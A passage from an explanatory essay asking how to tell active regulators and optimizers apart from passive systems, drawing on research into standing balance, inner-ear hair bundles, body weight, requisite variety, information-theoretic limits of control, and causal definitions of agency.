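To apply the test, the experimenter guesses which variable the system controls, calculates how far an unopposed disturbance would move it, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than calculated, something is opposing the disturbance. The experimenter can then look for the sense the system relies on and check that the opposition stops when that sense is blocked.

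The test can also show which of several related variables has a target. Marken describes a pilot who controls the pitch and roll shown on the cockpit display. If the display is wrong, the readings stay where the pilot wants them but the aircraft's actual pitch and roll don't, so the readings are the controlled variable.

The test's weakness is that a stiff spring also opposes disturbances. Once a mass on a spring has settled under a steady push d, the spring's force is exactly −d, as the equation for a control system requires. As the leaky integrator showed, a regulator and a stiff spring can both hold a mass to within 0.01 of its target under a push of 1. Without opposition the mass would have slid across the floor, so the test seems to find control in both cases. The test should instead compare the mass's movement with what the passive parts alone would allow. If we know that the only spring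 has a stiffness of 1, we should expect the mass to move by 1. If it moves by only 0.01, something else must be supplying 99% of the opposing force.

If a motor had only one position sensor, blocking it would show whether the motor was correcting its position actively or being held by passive stiffness. Blocking one sense is less decisive for a standing person, who can use sight, the inner ear and the feeling in the legs and feet.

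### Standing upright

A standing person resembles a pendulum balanced on its end. Treat the body as a mass m at a height h above the ankles, and let θ be a small lean from the position of balance. Gravity topples the body with a torque mghθ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the ankles act as a spring of stiffness K with damping c, then

mh²θ'' + cθ' + (K − mgh)θ = 0.

When K is greater than mgh, this is the equation of an ordinary spring and damper, and a person could stay upright with the muscles at constant tension. When K is less than mgh, the torque from gravity exceeds the spring's at every angle, so any lean grows. Damping slows the fall but can't prevent it. The critical stiffness is mgh, which for an average adult is between 11 and 12 newton-metres per degree.

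*Stiffness control of balance in quiet standing* (Winter, Patla and colleagues, 1998) proposed that the muscles are stiff enough to keep a standing person balanced, which would leave the nervous system little to do. Ten adults stood quietly for two minutes at each of three stance widths. The researchers compared the movements of the body's centre of mass and the centre of pressure, the point under the feet where the ground's push effectively acts. The centre of pressure lagged behind the centre of mass by only 4 milliseconds on average, whereas the researchers expected 150 to 250 milliseconds if the nervous system were reacting to sway. Closing the eyes made no significant difference.

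The small lag turned out to be poor evidence. Morasso and Schieppati (1999), in *Can muscle stiffness alone stabilize upright standing?*, pointed out that physics makes the two points move together whatever controls the ankles. If y is the horizontal position of the centre of mass and u that of the centre of pressure, Newton's law for the same pendulum is

y'' = (g/h)(y − u).

For a sway at frequency ω, y'' equals −ω²y, so u = (1 + ω²h/g)y. The centre of pressure moves exactly in step with the centre of mass but further, nearly twice as far if each sway takes two seconds. A spring, a motor and a nervous system with a long delay would all produce this pattern.

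Passive stiffness resists a movement at once, while the nervous system takes time to respond. *Direct measurement of human ankle stiffness during quiet standing* (Loram and Lakie, 2002) used this delay to isolate the passive stiffness. Fifteen people stood with their left foot on a plate that tilted by 0.055 degrees and back within 140 milliseconds. The change in torque was smaller than the natural fluctuations of a standing person, so Loram and Lakie averaged about 200 tilts. The first torque due to the nervous system appeared only as the tilt ended. Counting both legs, the passive stiffness was 91% of the critical value, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

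That average is weak evidence by itself. Six of the fifteen people scored above 100%, and the standard error of the mean is about 6 points, so the shortfall could be due to chance. But when Loram and Lakie tested the apparatus on a spring of known stiffness, it read 18% too high. Correcting for this would lower the average to about 77%.

Casadio, Morasso and Sanguineti (2005), in *Direct measurement of ankle stiffness during quiet standing*, used a larger tilt of about 1 degree, close to the largest ordinary sways, and measured a stiffness of 64 ± 8% of the critical value. They regard this as a lower bound and 91% as an upper bound, because muscles and tendons resist small stretches more stiffly than large ones. Even if the stiffness exceeded the critical value for tiny movements, the body would be stable only against small pushes, like a ball in a small dent at the top of a hill.

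Loram, Maganaris and Lakie, in *The passive human calf muscles in relation to standing I*, consider brief tilts unsuitable for studying slow sway and put the passive share much lower, at 10 to 15%. A person would fall on either estimate, and the dispute affects only how quickly. The times below are for an undamped fall already under way, with the mass 0.92 metres above the ankles.

| Passive stiffness, as a share of the critical value | Time for the lean to double |
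|---|---|
| None | 0.21 seconds |
| 15% | 0.23 seconds |
| 64% (Casadio and colleagues) | 0.35 seconds |
| 91% (Loram and Lakie) | 0.71 seconds |
| More than 100% | The lean shrinks instead |

An earlier estimate, by Winter and colleagues in 2001, put the stiffness 8.8% above the critical value. They plotted ankle torque against lean over ten seconds of standing and took the slope as the stiffness. Morasso and Sanguineti (2002), in *Ankle Muscle Stiffness Alone Cannot Stabilize Balance During Quiet Standing*, objected that the nervous system's commands to the muscles change during those ten seconds, so the slope includes their effect. Casadio and colleagues add that the method must give a value above 100% of the critical stiffness for anyone who manages to stand. It has the same flaw as measuring the stiffness of a motor-driven mass without switching off the motor. *Comparison of methods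 for determining parameters related to ankle joint quasi-stiffness* uses the term "quasi-stiffness" for a measure that combines passive and active contributions.

If the passive stiffness is below 100%, the muscles must supply the rest of the torque by changing their tension. They can't do this on a fixed schedule, because the torque has to increase or decrease depending on which way the body is falling. (Vibrating a pendulum's pivot up and down very fast can hold it upright without any sensing, but people don't stand that way.) The shortfall is therefore evidence of a feedback path from the body's lean to its muscles, but not of a target angle, since a correction that only kept the lean within certain limits would also keep people on their feet.

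People can't make up the shortfall by tensing their calves either. When Loram and Lakie's subjects raised their ankle torque from 5 to 25 newton-metres, the stiffness of one ankle rose only from about 5 to 6 newton-metres per degree. The muscle pulls on the heel through the Achilles tendon, and the softest spring in a series limits the stiffness of the whole. Loram and Lakie suggest that the muscle instead keeps moving the upper end of the tendon, like someone steadying a load by moving the anchor of the spring that holds it. Later ultrasound recordings fit this account, because they show that the calf muscles don't lengthen as the body sways forward, which they would if the sway merely stretched them.

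An active response isn't always useful. When people were balancing, their nervous system produced a small extra torque in both legs after each tilt of the plate. This torque pushed the body further in the direction the tilt had already moved it, possibly because the tilt felt like the start of a forward fall. The reaction disappeared when the researchers strapped people to a support and asked them to hold a steady torque.

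### Hair bundles of the inner ear

For some systems, we can use thermodynamics to predict passive behavior without knowing how the system works. Sensory cells in the inner ear have hair bundles, tufts of tiny rods that move in response to sound. In a dish, bullfrog hair bundles can swing back and forth without an external stimulus. The cell might be powering this movement, or the bundle might be so flexible that random impacts from surrounding molecules are enough to move it.

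In a passive system at a uniform temperature, the same flexibility determines both how far heat jostles an object and how far a steady force moves it. Let U(x) be the object's potential energy at position x, let f be a constant force, and write kT for the thermal energy, which is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. (This k is not a stiffness.) At equilibrium the probability of finding the object at x is proportional to

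e^(−(U(x) − fx)/kT),

and its average position is

⟨x⟩ = ∫ x e^(−(U − fx)/kT) dx / ∫ e^(−(U − fx)/kT) dx.

If we increase f slightly, differentiating each exponential brings down a factor x/kT. The quotient rule then gives

d⟨x⟩/df = (⟨x²⟩ − ⟨x⟩²)/kT.

The left-hand side is the response, meaning the average displacement per unit of force, and the bracket is the variance of the position. Therefore

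variance = response × kT.

A spring of stiffness K has a response of 1/K, so the variance of its position is kT/K. A hair bundle has a stiffness of about 1 millinewton per metre for large deflections, so heat would move it by only about 2 nanometres at that stiffness. But Martin, Hudspeth and Jülicher (2001), in *Comparison of a hair bundle's spontaneous oscillations with its response to mechanical stimulation*, recorded a bundle whose typical movement was 28 nanometres.

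Earlier researchers had inferred from such large movements that the bundles were active, but heat alone might also explain them. Bundles become much softer over the small range in which their ion channels open and close, and their stiffness there can even be negative. The potential energy then has two minima, and heat might knock the bundle from one to the other. The recorded positions did cluster around two values. The formula for the variance can test this explanation because it holds for a potential of any shape. It implies that a passive bundle that moves this much by itself must also yield easily to a small force.

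The relation also has a stricter form, called the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which must hold at each frequency separately:

C(ω) = 2kT χ''(ω)/ω.

C(ω) measures how much of the spontaneous motion occurs at frequency ω. When a small oscillating force acts on the object, χ''(ω) is the part of the response a quarter of a cycle out of step with the force, which determines how much energy the force puts in. For a spring of stiffness K in a fluid with drag λ and negligible inertia, the formula gives

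C(ω) = 2kTλ/(K² + λ²ω²).

Adding this up over all frequencies gives a variance of kT/K, in agreement with the static rule.

Martin and colleagues attached a glass fibre half a micrometre thick to the tip of a bundle. To measure the response, they moved the base of the fibre back and forth by 15 nanometres or less at various frequencies, with a two-second rest between one frequency and the next. The rests, when the base was still, gave them the bundle's own motion, which was strongest at about 8 cycles per second. From the response and the spontaneous motion they calculated the ratio

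ωC(ω) / (2kT χ''(ω)),

which is 1 at every frequency for a passive system at equilibrium. In a second bundle, which did not noticeably oscillate, the ratio stayed close to 1 throughout.

In the oscillating bundle, the ratio differed from 1 at every frequency measured. Below about 8 cycles per second it was negative, because the bundle was giving energy to the fibre. This makes the bundle active at that port, since it could keep supplying energy for as long as the cell powered it. At the highest frequencies the bundle absorbed energy, as a passive object would, but the ratio was about 4, so its fluctuations were about four times too strong for its response. Comparing fluctuations with response can therefore reveal an energy source even at frequencies where no energy comes out.

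The experiment establishes that the cell powers the movement, but that alone doesn't establish active correction, because a pendulum clock also has its own energy source. Martin and colleagues therefore examined the shape of the response, which ruled out a force that only cancels friction but fitted a model in which an active force inside the bundle follows the bundle's position with a delay. That model contains a feedback path, though the evidence for it comes from the fit rather than the violation of the theorem.

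Dinis, Martin and colleagues later extended the comparison in *Fluctuation-response theorem for the active noisy oscillator of the hair-cell bundle* (2014), using a generalized relation that also covers driven systems in a steady state. The relation replaces position with a variable that combines position and a hidden quantity related to the active force. They had to estimate the hidden quantity from the recordings. With the new variable, the ratio stayed between 0.5 and 2, and simulated bundles that obeyed the relation exactly showed similar scatter.

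Sheth, Bozovic and Levine (2020), in *Violation of generalized fluctuation theorems in adaptively driven steady states*, suggested that the failure of a generalized fluctuation theorem could reveal feedback. The version they used applies to fluctuations around the system's average cycle. In their models, it held when the driving force did not depend on the size of the swing and failed when the force did.

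Neither result is a clear test for a regulator. The model that Dinis and colleagues fitted to the bundle has an active force that depends on position, yet it obeys their generalized relation, so obeying that relation doesn't rule out feedback. Failing the version used by Sheth and colleagues doesn't prove a regulator exists either. In their equations, the relation fails because the speed of the cycle depends on the size of the swing, as it does in a pendulum clock, where a wide swing takes slightly longer than a narrow one.

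### Body weight

Two models explain why an adult's weight often changes little from year to year. In the "set point" model, the body compares its weight or fat with a target and adjusts appetite or energy use to reduce the difference. In the "settling point" model, a heavier body burns more energy, so at a constant intake, weight rises or falls until the energy burnt equals the energy eaten, much as a pond rises until its outflow matches the rain. John Speakman and colleagues compared the two models in a 2011 review. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* reports that there is still no consensus, and describes a third model, the "dual intervention point", that combines the two.

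Both models predict that weight will level off after a disturbance. Suppose that something removes p kilocalories a day from the body, and let w be the change in weight in kilograms. For each kilogram lost, the body burns e kilocalories a day less and the person eats k kilocalories a day more. If each kilogram of body weight stores ρ kilocalories, then

ρw' = −(e + k)w − p.

This equation has the same form as the one for the marble in honey, and weight settles at w = −p/(e + k). Here e corresponds to passive stiffness and k to active correction. In the settling-point model, k is zero or nearly zero. Researchers can estimate only the sum e + k from changes in a person's weight over time, so they need an independent estimate of e to find k.

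A diet is a poor way to measure k, because the dieter deliberately changes food intake, the same quantity that appetite would change. In 2016 David Polidori and colleagues avoided this problem by using an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug that makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. The drug removes calories without requiring patients to eat less. Researchers can then use a mathematical model of metabolism to calculate a patient's food intake from their weight.

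Hall's *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction, GLP-1 Receptor Agonism, and Bariatric Surgery* reports that this method gave a k of 95 kilocalories a day per kilogram lost. *Dietary and Behavioral Strategies for Weight Loss and Weight Loss Maintenance* gives a similar figure of about 100.

Suppose the drug removes 300 kilocalories a day and e is 25. Without any change in appetite, the patient would eventually lose 12 kilograms. With k = 95, weight loss stops at 2.5 kilograms, by which time the patient is eating about 240 kilocalories a day more than before. But if e were 50, the same loss of 2.5 kilograms would imply that k was only 70. Any error in e, the passive part, therefore produces an equal and opposite error in the estimate of k, the active part. The method also assumes that the drug affects appetite only through weight loss.

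If the estimate is even roughly right, appetite opposes weight loss much more strongly than the passive fall in energy use does. This is evidence that body weight feeds back on eating, and against a settling point without such feedback. It also suggests that a treatment could lower weight by pushing harder or by weakening the opposition. In Hall's models of surgery and appetite-reducing drugs, the treatments can change both the push and k. In the example above, halving k would increase the loss from 2.5 to 4.1 kilograms.

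The estimate doesn't show that the body has a target weight. Hall's equation measures weight loss from the patient's starting weight, but that weight need not be a target. The heater in the earlier example responded to how far the room was below 25 °C, yet the room settled at 20 °C.

*Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* describes how appetite feedback can work without a fixed target weight. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, which reduces eating. If one line shows how much an animal eats at each level of fat, and another shows the level of fat each intake would eventually produce, the animal's fat settles where the lines cross. Anything that shifts either line moves the crossing.

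*Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* (Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues, 2014) objects to set points on the grounds that active regulation towards a particular weight is hard to reconcile with the worldwide rise in obesity. The rise is evidence against a fixed target, but it is compatible with appetite feedback. With e = 25 and k = 95, food that tempted people to eat 600 kilocalories a day more at every weight would make them settle 5 kilograms heavier, although their appetite would still respond just as strongly to each kilogram lost.

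## Must the correction use information about the disturbance?

A person's blood leptin level depends on how much fat they carry, and their appetite depends on that level. A heavier body also burns more energy, but this doesn't require a signal like leptin. Perhaps an optimizer is a system whose corrections use information about the disturbance, whereas a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl without using any.

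### Shields and parries

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist Ross Ashby describes two ways to protect something from disturbances. A tortoise's shell weakens every blow and bite before it reaches the soft tissue. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and meet each thrust with the right parry. Ashby nonetheless calls the two methods "fundamentally the same", because both keep the variety of the attacks from reaching the body.

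In this view, a good regulator blocks information. If an air conditioner works perfectly and the blinds are closed, nobody in the room can tell how hot it is outside. A stiff spring also blocks information. Suppose a constant push is equally likely to have any strength from −1 to 1, and we measure where a mass on a spring comes to rest to the nearest 0.01. With a stiffness of 1, the mass has about 200 possible resting places, so measuring its position gives us about log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits of information about the push. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) With a stiffness of 100, the only possible readings are −0.01, 0 and 0.01. The reading is 0 half the time, and we learn 1.5 bits on average.

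Ashby describes regulation as a game played on a table of letters. The disturbance sets the row. The regulator observes the row and then selects a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always get outcome a by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it gives the same response every time, all three outcomes occur. If it has only α and β, it can get a after disturbances 1 and 2 but not after 3.

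No column of this table contains the same letter twice, so each response can produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance. With c responses, at most c disturbances can share an outcome. r disturbances must therefore produce at least r/c different outcomes, which is Ashby's law of requisite variety.

Having many responses isn't enough, because they also have to match the disturbances. A fencer who parries at random may use as many different parries as a skilled one. Ashby's version of the law for random disturbances allows for this. It uses the entropy H, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). In modern notation, the law is

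H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D; R),

where D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. I(D; R) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces our uncertainty about D. For the random fencer it is zero.

This version of the law does not apply to a bowl, because a single column of the bowl's table contains the same outcome many times. Ashby extended the law to such tables. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by a further log₂ k bits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* attributes a constant reduction of this kind to buffering, so active regulation has to remove only the remaining variety. If a marble may start from any of eight places in a bowl, it reaches the bottom from all eight when the regulator does nothing, so the column for doing nothing contains the same outcome eight times. Buffering then removes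 all log₂ 8 = 3 bits of variety, and the response does not have to depend on where the marble started.

### What is a measurement worth?

In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a similar bound for a controller that measures the system it acts on. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X' its state afterwards, and C the state of the controller. Then

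H(X) − H(X') ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The left-hand side is the amount of uncertainty that control removes. ΔH_open is the most that the same actions could remove without measurement, over all starting distributions of states. Engineers call control open-loop if it uses no measurement and closed-loop if it does.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof. A measurement reduces the average uncertainty about X to H(X) − I(X; C). Given its reading, the controller applies one particular action, as an open-loop controller would, so it can remove at most ΔH_open more. Someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the result, X', as someone who does, so H(X') is at least H(X) − I(X; C) − ΔH_open.

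Suppose the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and we want it to be 0.

| Available actions | Measurement | Information used | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or flip | None | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Keep or flip | Wrong 11% of the time | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Keep or flip | Perfect | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Reset to 0 | None | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Touchette and Lloyd explain that the controller needs information in the first three cases because its actions are not dissipative. Keeping or flipping the state leaves two possible states distinct. A reset merges them into one, as a bowl with friction brings marbles from different starting places to the same spot.

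The same is true of positions. Suppose a carriage is somewhere on a 1-metre track, and a motor can only shift it by a chosen distance. A sensor that reads the position to the nearest centimetre supplies 6.6 bits. If the motor moves the carriage back by that reading, the carriage ends up within a 1-centimetre interval, so control removes exactly as many bits as the sensor supplied. A V-shaped track with friction would remove at least as many without a sensor.

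A controller can also fail to use all the information it measures. If the carriage's position and the sensor's error follow bell curves of the same width, the sensor supplies half a bit of information about the position. If the motor then moves the carriage back by the full reading, the position is as uncertain as before, but moving it back by half the reading reduces the uncertainty by half a bit.

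The bound also implies that if we know the available actions and the system becomes more predictable than ΔH_open allows, the controller must have had information about the starting state. This doesn't show that the controller did what its owner wanted, because a controller that reliably sets the bit to 1 when its owner wanted 0 also removes one bit of uncertainty.

Touchette and Lloyd summarize their result as each bit of information removing at most one extra bit of entropy. Here "extra" means beyond the most that open-loop control can remove from any starting distribution. From a particular starting distribution, one bit of information can increase the entropy removed by much more than one bit. For example, suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 32 hollows on a tray, 16 on the left and 16 on the right. One button tips every left-hand hollow into a central pocket, another does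 the same on the right, and we may press only one. If we press the left button without looking, the uncertainty falls from 5 bits to 3. If we first learn which half the marble is in, which is one bit, we can press the matching button and bring the uncertainty to zero.

The one bit of information therefore increases the reduction by 3 bits here. The bound still holds, because the left button would remove 4 bits without measurement if the marble were certain to be on the left, so the bound is 4 + 1 = 5 bits. The buttons account for most of the reduction, and the information only determines which one to press. Similarly, a sensor-controlled damper removes energy at every setting, and the sensors only help select the setting.

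### When measurement is unavoidable

Control is impossible without measurement when the system drives different states apart on its own and the available actions cannot bring them together. Touchette and Lloyd simulate a chaotic system in which small differences grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. To keep the state within an interval of a given width, the controller has to measure the state at every step to within an interval 1.5 times narrower.

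The same reasoning gives a minimum information rate for keeping a person standing. If the ankles have 64% of the critical stiffness, a lean that is already growing doubles in about 0.35 seconds, and each doubling adds one bit of uncertainty along the direction of the fall. If the muscles' corrections can only shift the body's motion, they must use at least 2.9 bits of information per second. The minimum is 1.4 bits per second at 91% of the critical stiffness and zero above 100%, because the lean then shrinks without correction.

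So a person with stiff enough springs strapped to their ankles could stand without any measurement, assuming the springs themselves don't count as measuring anything.

### Is a spring a sensor?

Under the bound, a spring can count as the controller. Take the marble in thick honey again, but on a flat floor, so that x' = u, where x is the marble's position and u is the push on it. A push chosen in advance moves every possible starting position by the same distance, so it removes no uncertainty. If a spring supplies the push u = −x instead, the range of possible positions shrinks to a sixteenth of its width in about 2.8 units of time, which removes 4 bits of uncertainty. The spring's extension equals the marble's position, so it carries all 4 bits of information.

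| System | Controller | ΔH_open | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble and spring | None | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Marble | Spring | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Marble | Motor with a position sensor | 0 bits | 4 bits |

The first two rows describe the same object. Whether the marble's return uses information depends on which parts we assign to the controller. Whether the door closer was optimal depended on the same kind of choice.

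Touchette and Lloyd simplify their analysis by merging the sensor and the actuator (the part that acts on the system) into one device, which makes it easy for the spring to qualify. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) keeps them separate and requires, for closed-loop control, that the sensor share information with the system and the actuator share information with the sensor. A spring still meets both conditions if we call its extension the sensor's reading and its tension the actuator's state.

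Timing doesn't exclude the spring either. Touchette and Lloyd note that in continuous time even a controller that follows a fixed schedule becomes correlated with the system it is moving, so correlation no longer implies measurement. They suggest counting only information that the controller's history doesn't already contain. But whenever an unpredictable gust moves the marble, the spring's extension changes at once, and that change counts as new information by this standard. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports an analogous bound on physical entropy for controllers that act repeatedly, but that bound also takes the division between system and controller as given.

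### Scrambling the information

We can test whether a system needs the information it has by removing that information and seeing whether anything goes wrong. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test starts with many copies of a system, each in its own environment. We swap the systems among the environments at random, which destroys any correlation between system and environment but changes nothing else about either. We then run the swapped and unswapped copies for the same time and compare how well they have lasted, as measured by the entropy of the system's state. This entropy is low if the system keeps to a small range of states and high if it falls apart.

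Swapping rocks between fields does not make them more likely to crumble within a year. Similarly, a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea is just as likely to last another hour. The swap test therefore excludes hurricanes, although an energy criterion would include them because they need a continual supply of energy. Birds that have hidden food do badly when swapped between forests, because their memories no longer match the hiding places.

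Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate an agent that looks for food. The food is in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle with a correct record of where the food is. It moves one place at a time, eats when it comes within one place of the food, and dies if it goes too long without eating. Completely scrambling the record sends many agents the wrong way, and 24% never come within reach of the food.

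The record contains log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, but the agent doesn't need all of them. If the food is in one of the middle three places, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't matter which one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore look for the partial scrambling that removes the most information without harming the agent. The 1.37 bits that remain are the agent's semantic information.

In 2023 Damian Sowinski and colleagues applied the test to a simulated forager by adding noise to its sensor. The forager's life expectancy hardly fell until the noise passed a certain level, and then it dropped sharply.

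A thermostat needs a modified test, because it survives in a cold room. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other measures of success, such as the probability that the state stays within a chosen set. We could use the probability that the room stays near 20 °C, but someone has to choose that temperature. Scrambling the thermostat's reading once would also do little harm, because it would soon take a new one. We would have to keep scrambling the readings, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert do in a second version of the test that disrupts the flow of information at every step.

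For a mass that a motor holds in place, we can do this by replacing the sensor's signal with a recording from another day. The motor then pushes at the wrong times, and the mass wanders away from its target. Doing the same to a mass on a spring would mean giving the spring an extension that doesn't match the mass's position, which is impossible while the two are attached.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also note that their analysis ignores the energy that scrambling adds or removes, and they doubt that this is always justified when a system and its environment have a large interaction energy. They propose looking for ways to scramble information without moving much energy. Checking whether this is possible is a good way to distinguish a signal from a spring.

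### A separate signal path

We can say that a correction uses a separate signal if scrambling the link between the error and the correcting force takes much less energy than the correction does. Stretching a spring of stiffness 1 by one unit takes ½ unit of energy, the same amount the spring releases as it pulls the mass back. Overwriting a sensor's reading, however, takes a tiny fraction of the energy that the motor uses. Powers described this asymmetry in nerves and muscles.

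In principle, information can yield far more energy than it takes to acquire. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a million joules of food in one of two places, with time to visit only one. Knowing which place to visit raises the average gain by half a million joules. At room temperature, acquiring that one bit theoretically requires at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

| System | What links the error to the correction | Separate signal? |
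|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring with a damper | The spring's own extension | No |
| Mass held by a motor with PD or integral control | A sensor's signal | Yes |
| Mass on a spring with a sensor-controlled damper | The signal that sets the valve | Yes |
| Electric motor running on a battery | The voltage its own turning generates | No |
| Pond that overflows its bank | The height of the water itself | No |

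In the electric motor, the opposing voltage multiplied by the current is the mechanical power. We can't alter that voltage without altering the power, so it isn't a separate signal. The answers in the table match the usual judgement about which systems contain a regulator, whereas the energy criterion misclassified several. They also don't depend on whether we call the spring a controller or part of the system, because renaming it doesn't make its extension any easier to scramble.

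A pendulum clock is a harder case. The pendulum's position determines when the falling weight pushes it, and releasing the push takes very little energy. This is a separate signal, and scrambling it would stop the clock. But the push has the same strength whether the swing is too wide or too narrow. If we removed all information about the width of the swing, as in one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's partial scramblings, the clock would recover from a draught just as well. The clock therefore uses information about where the pendulum is, but not about how the draught has changed its swing.

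Having a signal about the error isn't sufficient either, because a system may use it badly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a variant of their agent that moves away from food and survives better when its information is scrambled. Similarly, a heating thermostat connected to an air conditioner cools a room that is already too cold, whereas random readings would sometimes let the room warm up.

A separate signal can also arise by accident. Suppose a log floats above a hole in the bed of a pond. When the water level drops, the log settles over the hole and blocks it, and when the level rises, the log lifts and lets water out again. Lifting the log a little may take far less energy than the escaping water carries, so the pond passes the test, as does the thermostat assembled by chance in a scrapyard.

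The test has no natural threshold for "much less energy". One hydraulic valve might direct a thousand joules with one joule at its input, while another might direct only two. Real sensors also push back slightly on whatever they measure. Springs and electronic sensors are so far apart that the choice of threshold doesn't affect how we classify them, but for devices in between, we can only measure the ratio of input energy to the energy it directs.

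## Would the system act differently if its target or surroundings were changed?

Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target temperature but leaves the sensor, the heater and the room as they are. Replacing the heater with a cooler changes what the thermostat's actions do, while the target stays the same. A system that responds well to one of these kinds of change may respond badly to the other.

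### Changing the target

According to Powers, control requires an adjustable signal, called the reference signal, that represents the target. If the helper who levels the seesaw wants a different angle, they will hold the board there using the same eyes and muscles.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes the same arrangement in a car's cruise control. A sensor measures the car's speed, and the difference between that and a stored speed, say 65 miles per hour, controls the throttle. Buttons raise or lower the stored speed. A human driver has no such buttons, and if a passenger asks the driver to slow down, the driver may speed up instead. In living things the target is set from inside, so we can't always change it, even when it is adjustable.

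Tilting a bowl also changes where a marble comes to rest. Near the bottom of a round bowl the potential energy is ½kx². A small tilt adds a constant sideways force, which we can write as kx*, and the potential energy becomes

½kx² − kx*x = ½k(x − x*)² − ½k(x*)².

A mass under PD control behaves like a marble in the same bowl, with the lowest point at the stored number x*. Overwriting x* therefore moves the point where the mass settles, just as tilting the bowl moves the point where the marble settles.

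A steady wind of strength kx* would have the same effect on the marble as moving its target to x*. A new target and a lasting disturbance are also equivalent in the equation for PD control. They differ under integral control, because a constant push leaves the resting place unchanged and a new x* moves it. But they also differ for a ball in a V-shaped groove, where a weak push leaves the ball at the bottom and sliding the groove moves it.

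Perhaps an optimizer differs from a system that merely settles in how little energy it takes to change its target. Suppose a constant force of 1 pushes a mass to the left, and we want the mass to rest one unit further to the right. If a spring holds the mass, whoever moves the spring's anchor must do 1 unit of work. If a motor holds it, overwriting the target x* takes almost no energy, and the battery supplies the unit of work.

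This criterion doesn't separate regulators from systems that merely settle. Suppose a pond of 100 square metres is fed by a stream and overflows across a movable 5-kilogram board. Raising the board by 10 centimetres takes about 5 joules. The stream then fills the pond to the new level, adding ten tonnes of water with about 4,900 joules of potential energy relative to the old surface. The pond's target takes little energy to adjust, even though the pond has no separate signal about its water level. An aquarium heater fixed at 25 °C by the factory has a separate signal about the water temperature, but no dial for changing its target.

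Flint lists retargetability as one dimension along which optimizing systems differ. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that it's unclear how this property could identify the agent within a system, because changing almost any part of the system changes where it ends up. They propose changing the effects of the agent's actions instead.

### Changing what actions do

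Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water as well as any designed plug, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

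Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its actual position (X) matches its choice only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

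and by going left, with probability 0.30. The causal graph has an arrow from D to X and another from X to U.

Kenton and colleagues then pair each variable with a second variable, its mechanism, which specifies how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, that of U is how often the cheese is on each side, and that of D is the mouse's rule for choosing. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials changes its rule, which adds an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. The mouse also changes its rule if the ice starts to send it the wrong way 75% of the time, which adds an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D.

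Further experiments can distinguish ends from means. If the experimenter arranges that getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse has no reason to care about slipping, so its position was only a means. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it has no reason to respond to where the cheese is either. A response that disappears in this way depends on the choice's effects.

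Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind correctly identifies decisions and utilities under certain assumptions. One assumption is that agents choose the best available rule after each change, which real animals and machines often don't do. The system must also have a way to find out about the change.

An ordinary thermostat fails this test because it doesn't adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. Similarly, they argue that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the training process adapts but the trained policy generally doesn't, because it no longer changes.

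A bowl and its maker together also pass, because if marbles fell upwards, someone who makes bowls to hold marbles would make them open downwards. Including the creation process therefore separates thermostats and bowls from natural valleys, but not from each other. It also excludes the thermostat that fell together by chance in a scrapyard, as Bedau's appeal to value did.

### A motor connected backwards

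Suppose someone swaps the wires of a motor that holds a mass at a target by PD control. The motor now pushes the mass away from the target, and the damping term speeds the mass up. With m = c = k = 1, a mass released at rest one unit from its target is about 900 units away after five units of time. The PD controller fails the test, and so does the integral controller. The test is therefore stricter than the distinction between passive and active systems, because ordinary regulators of both kinds fail it.

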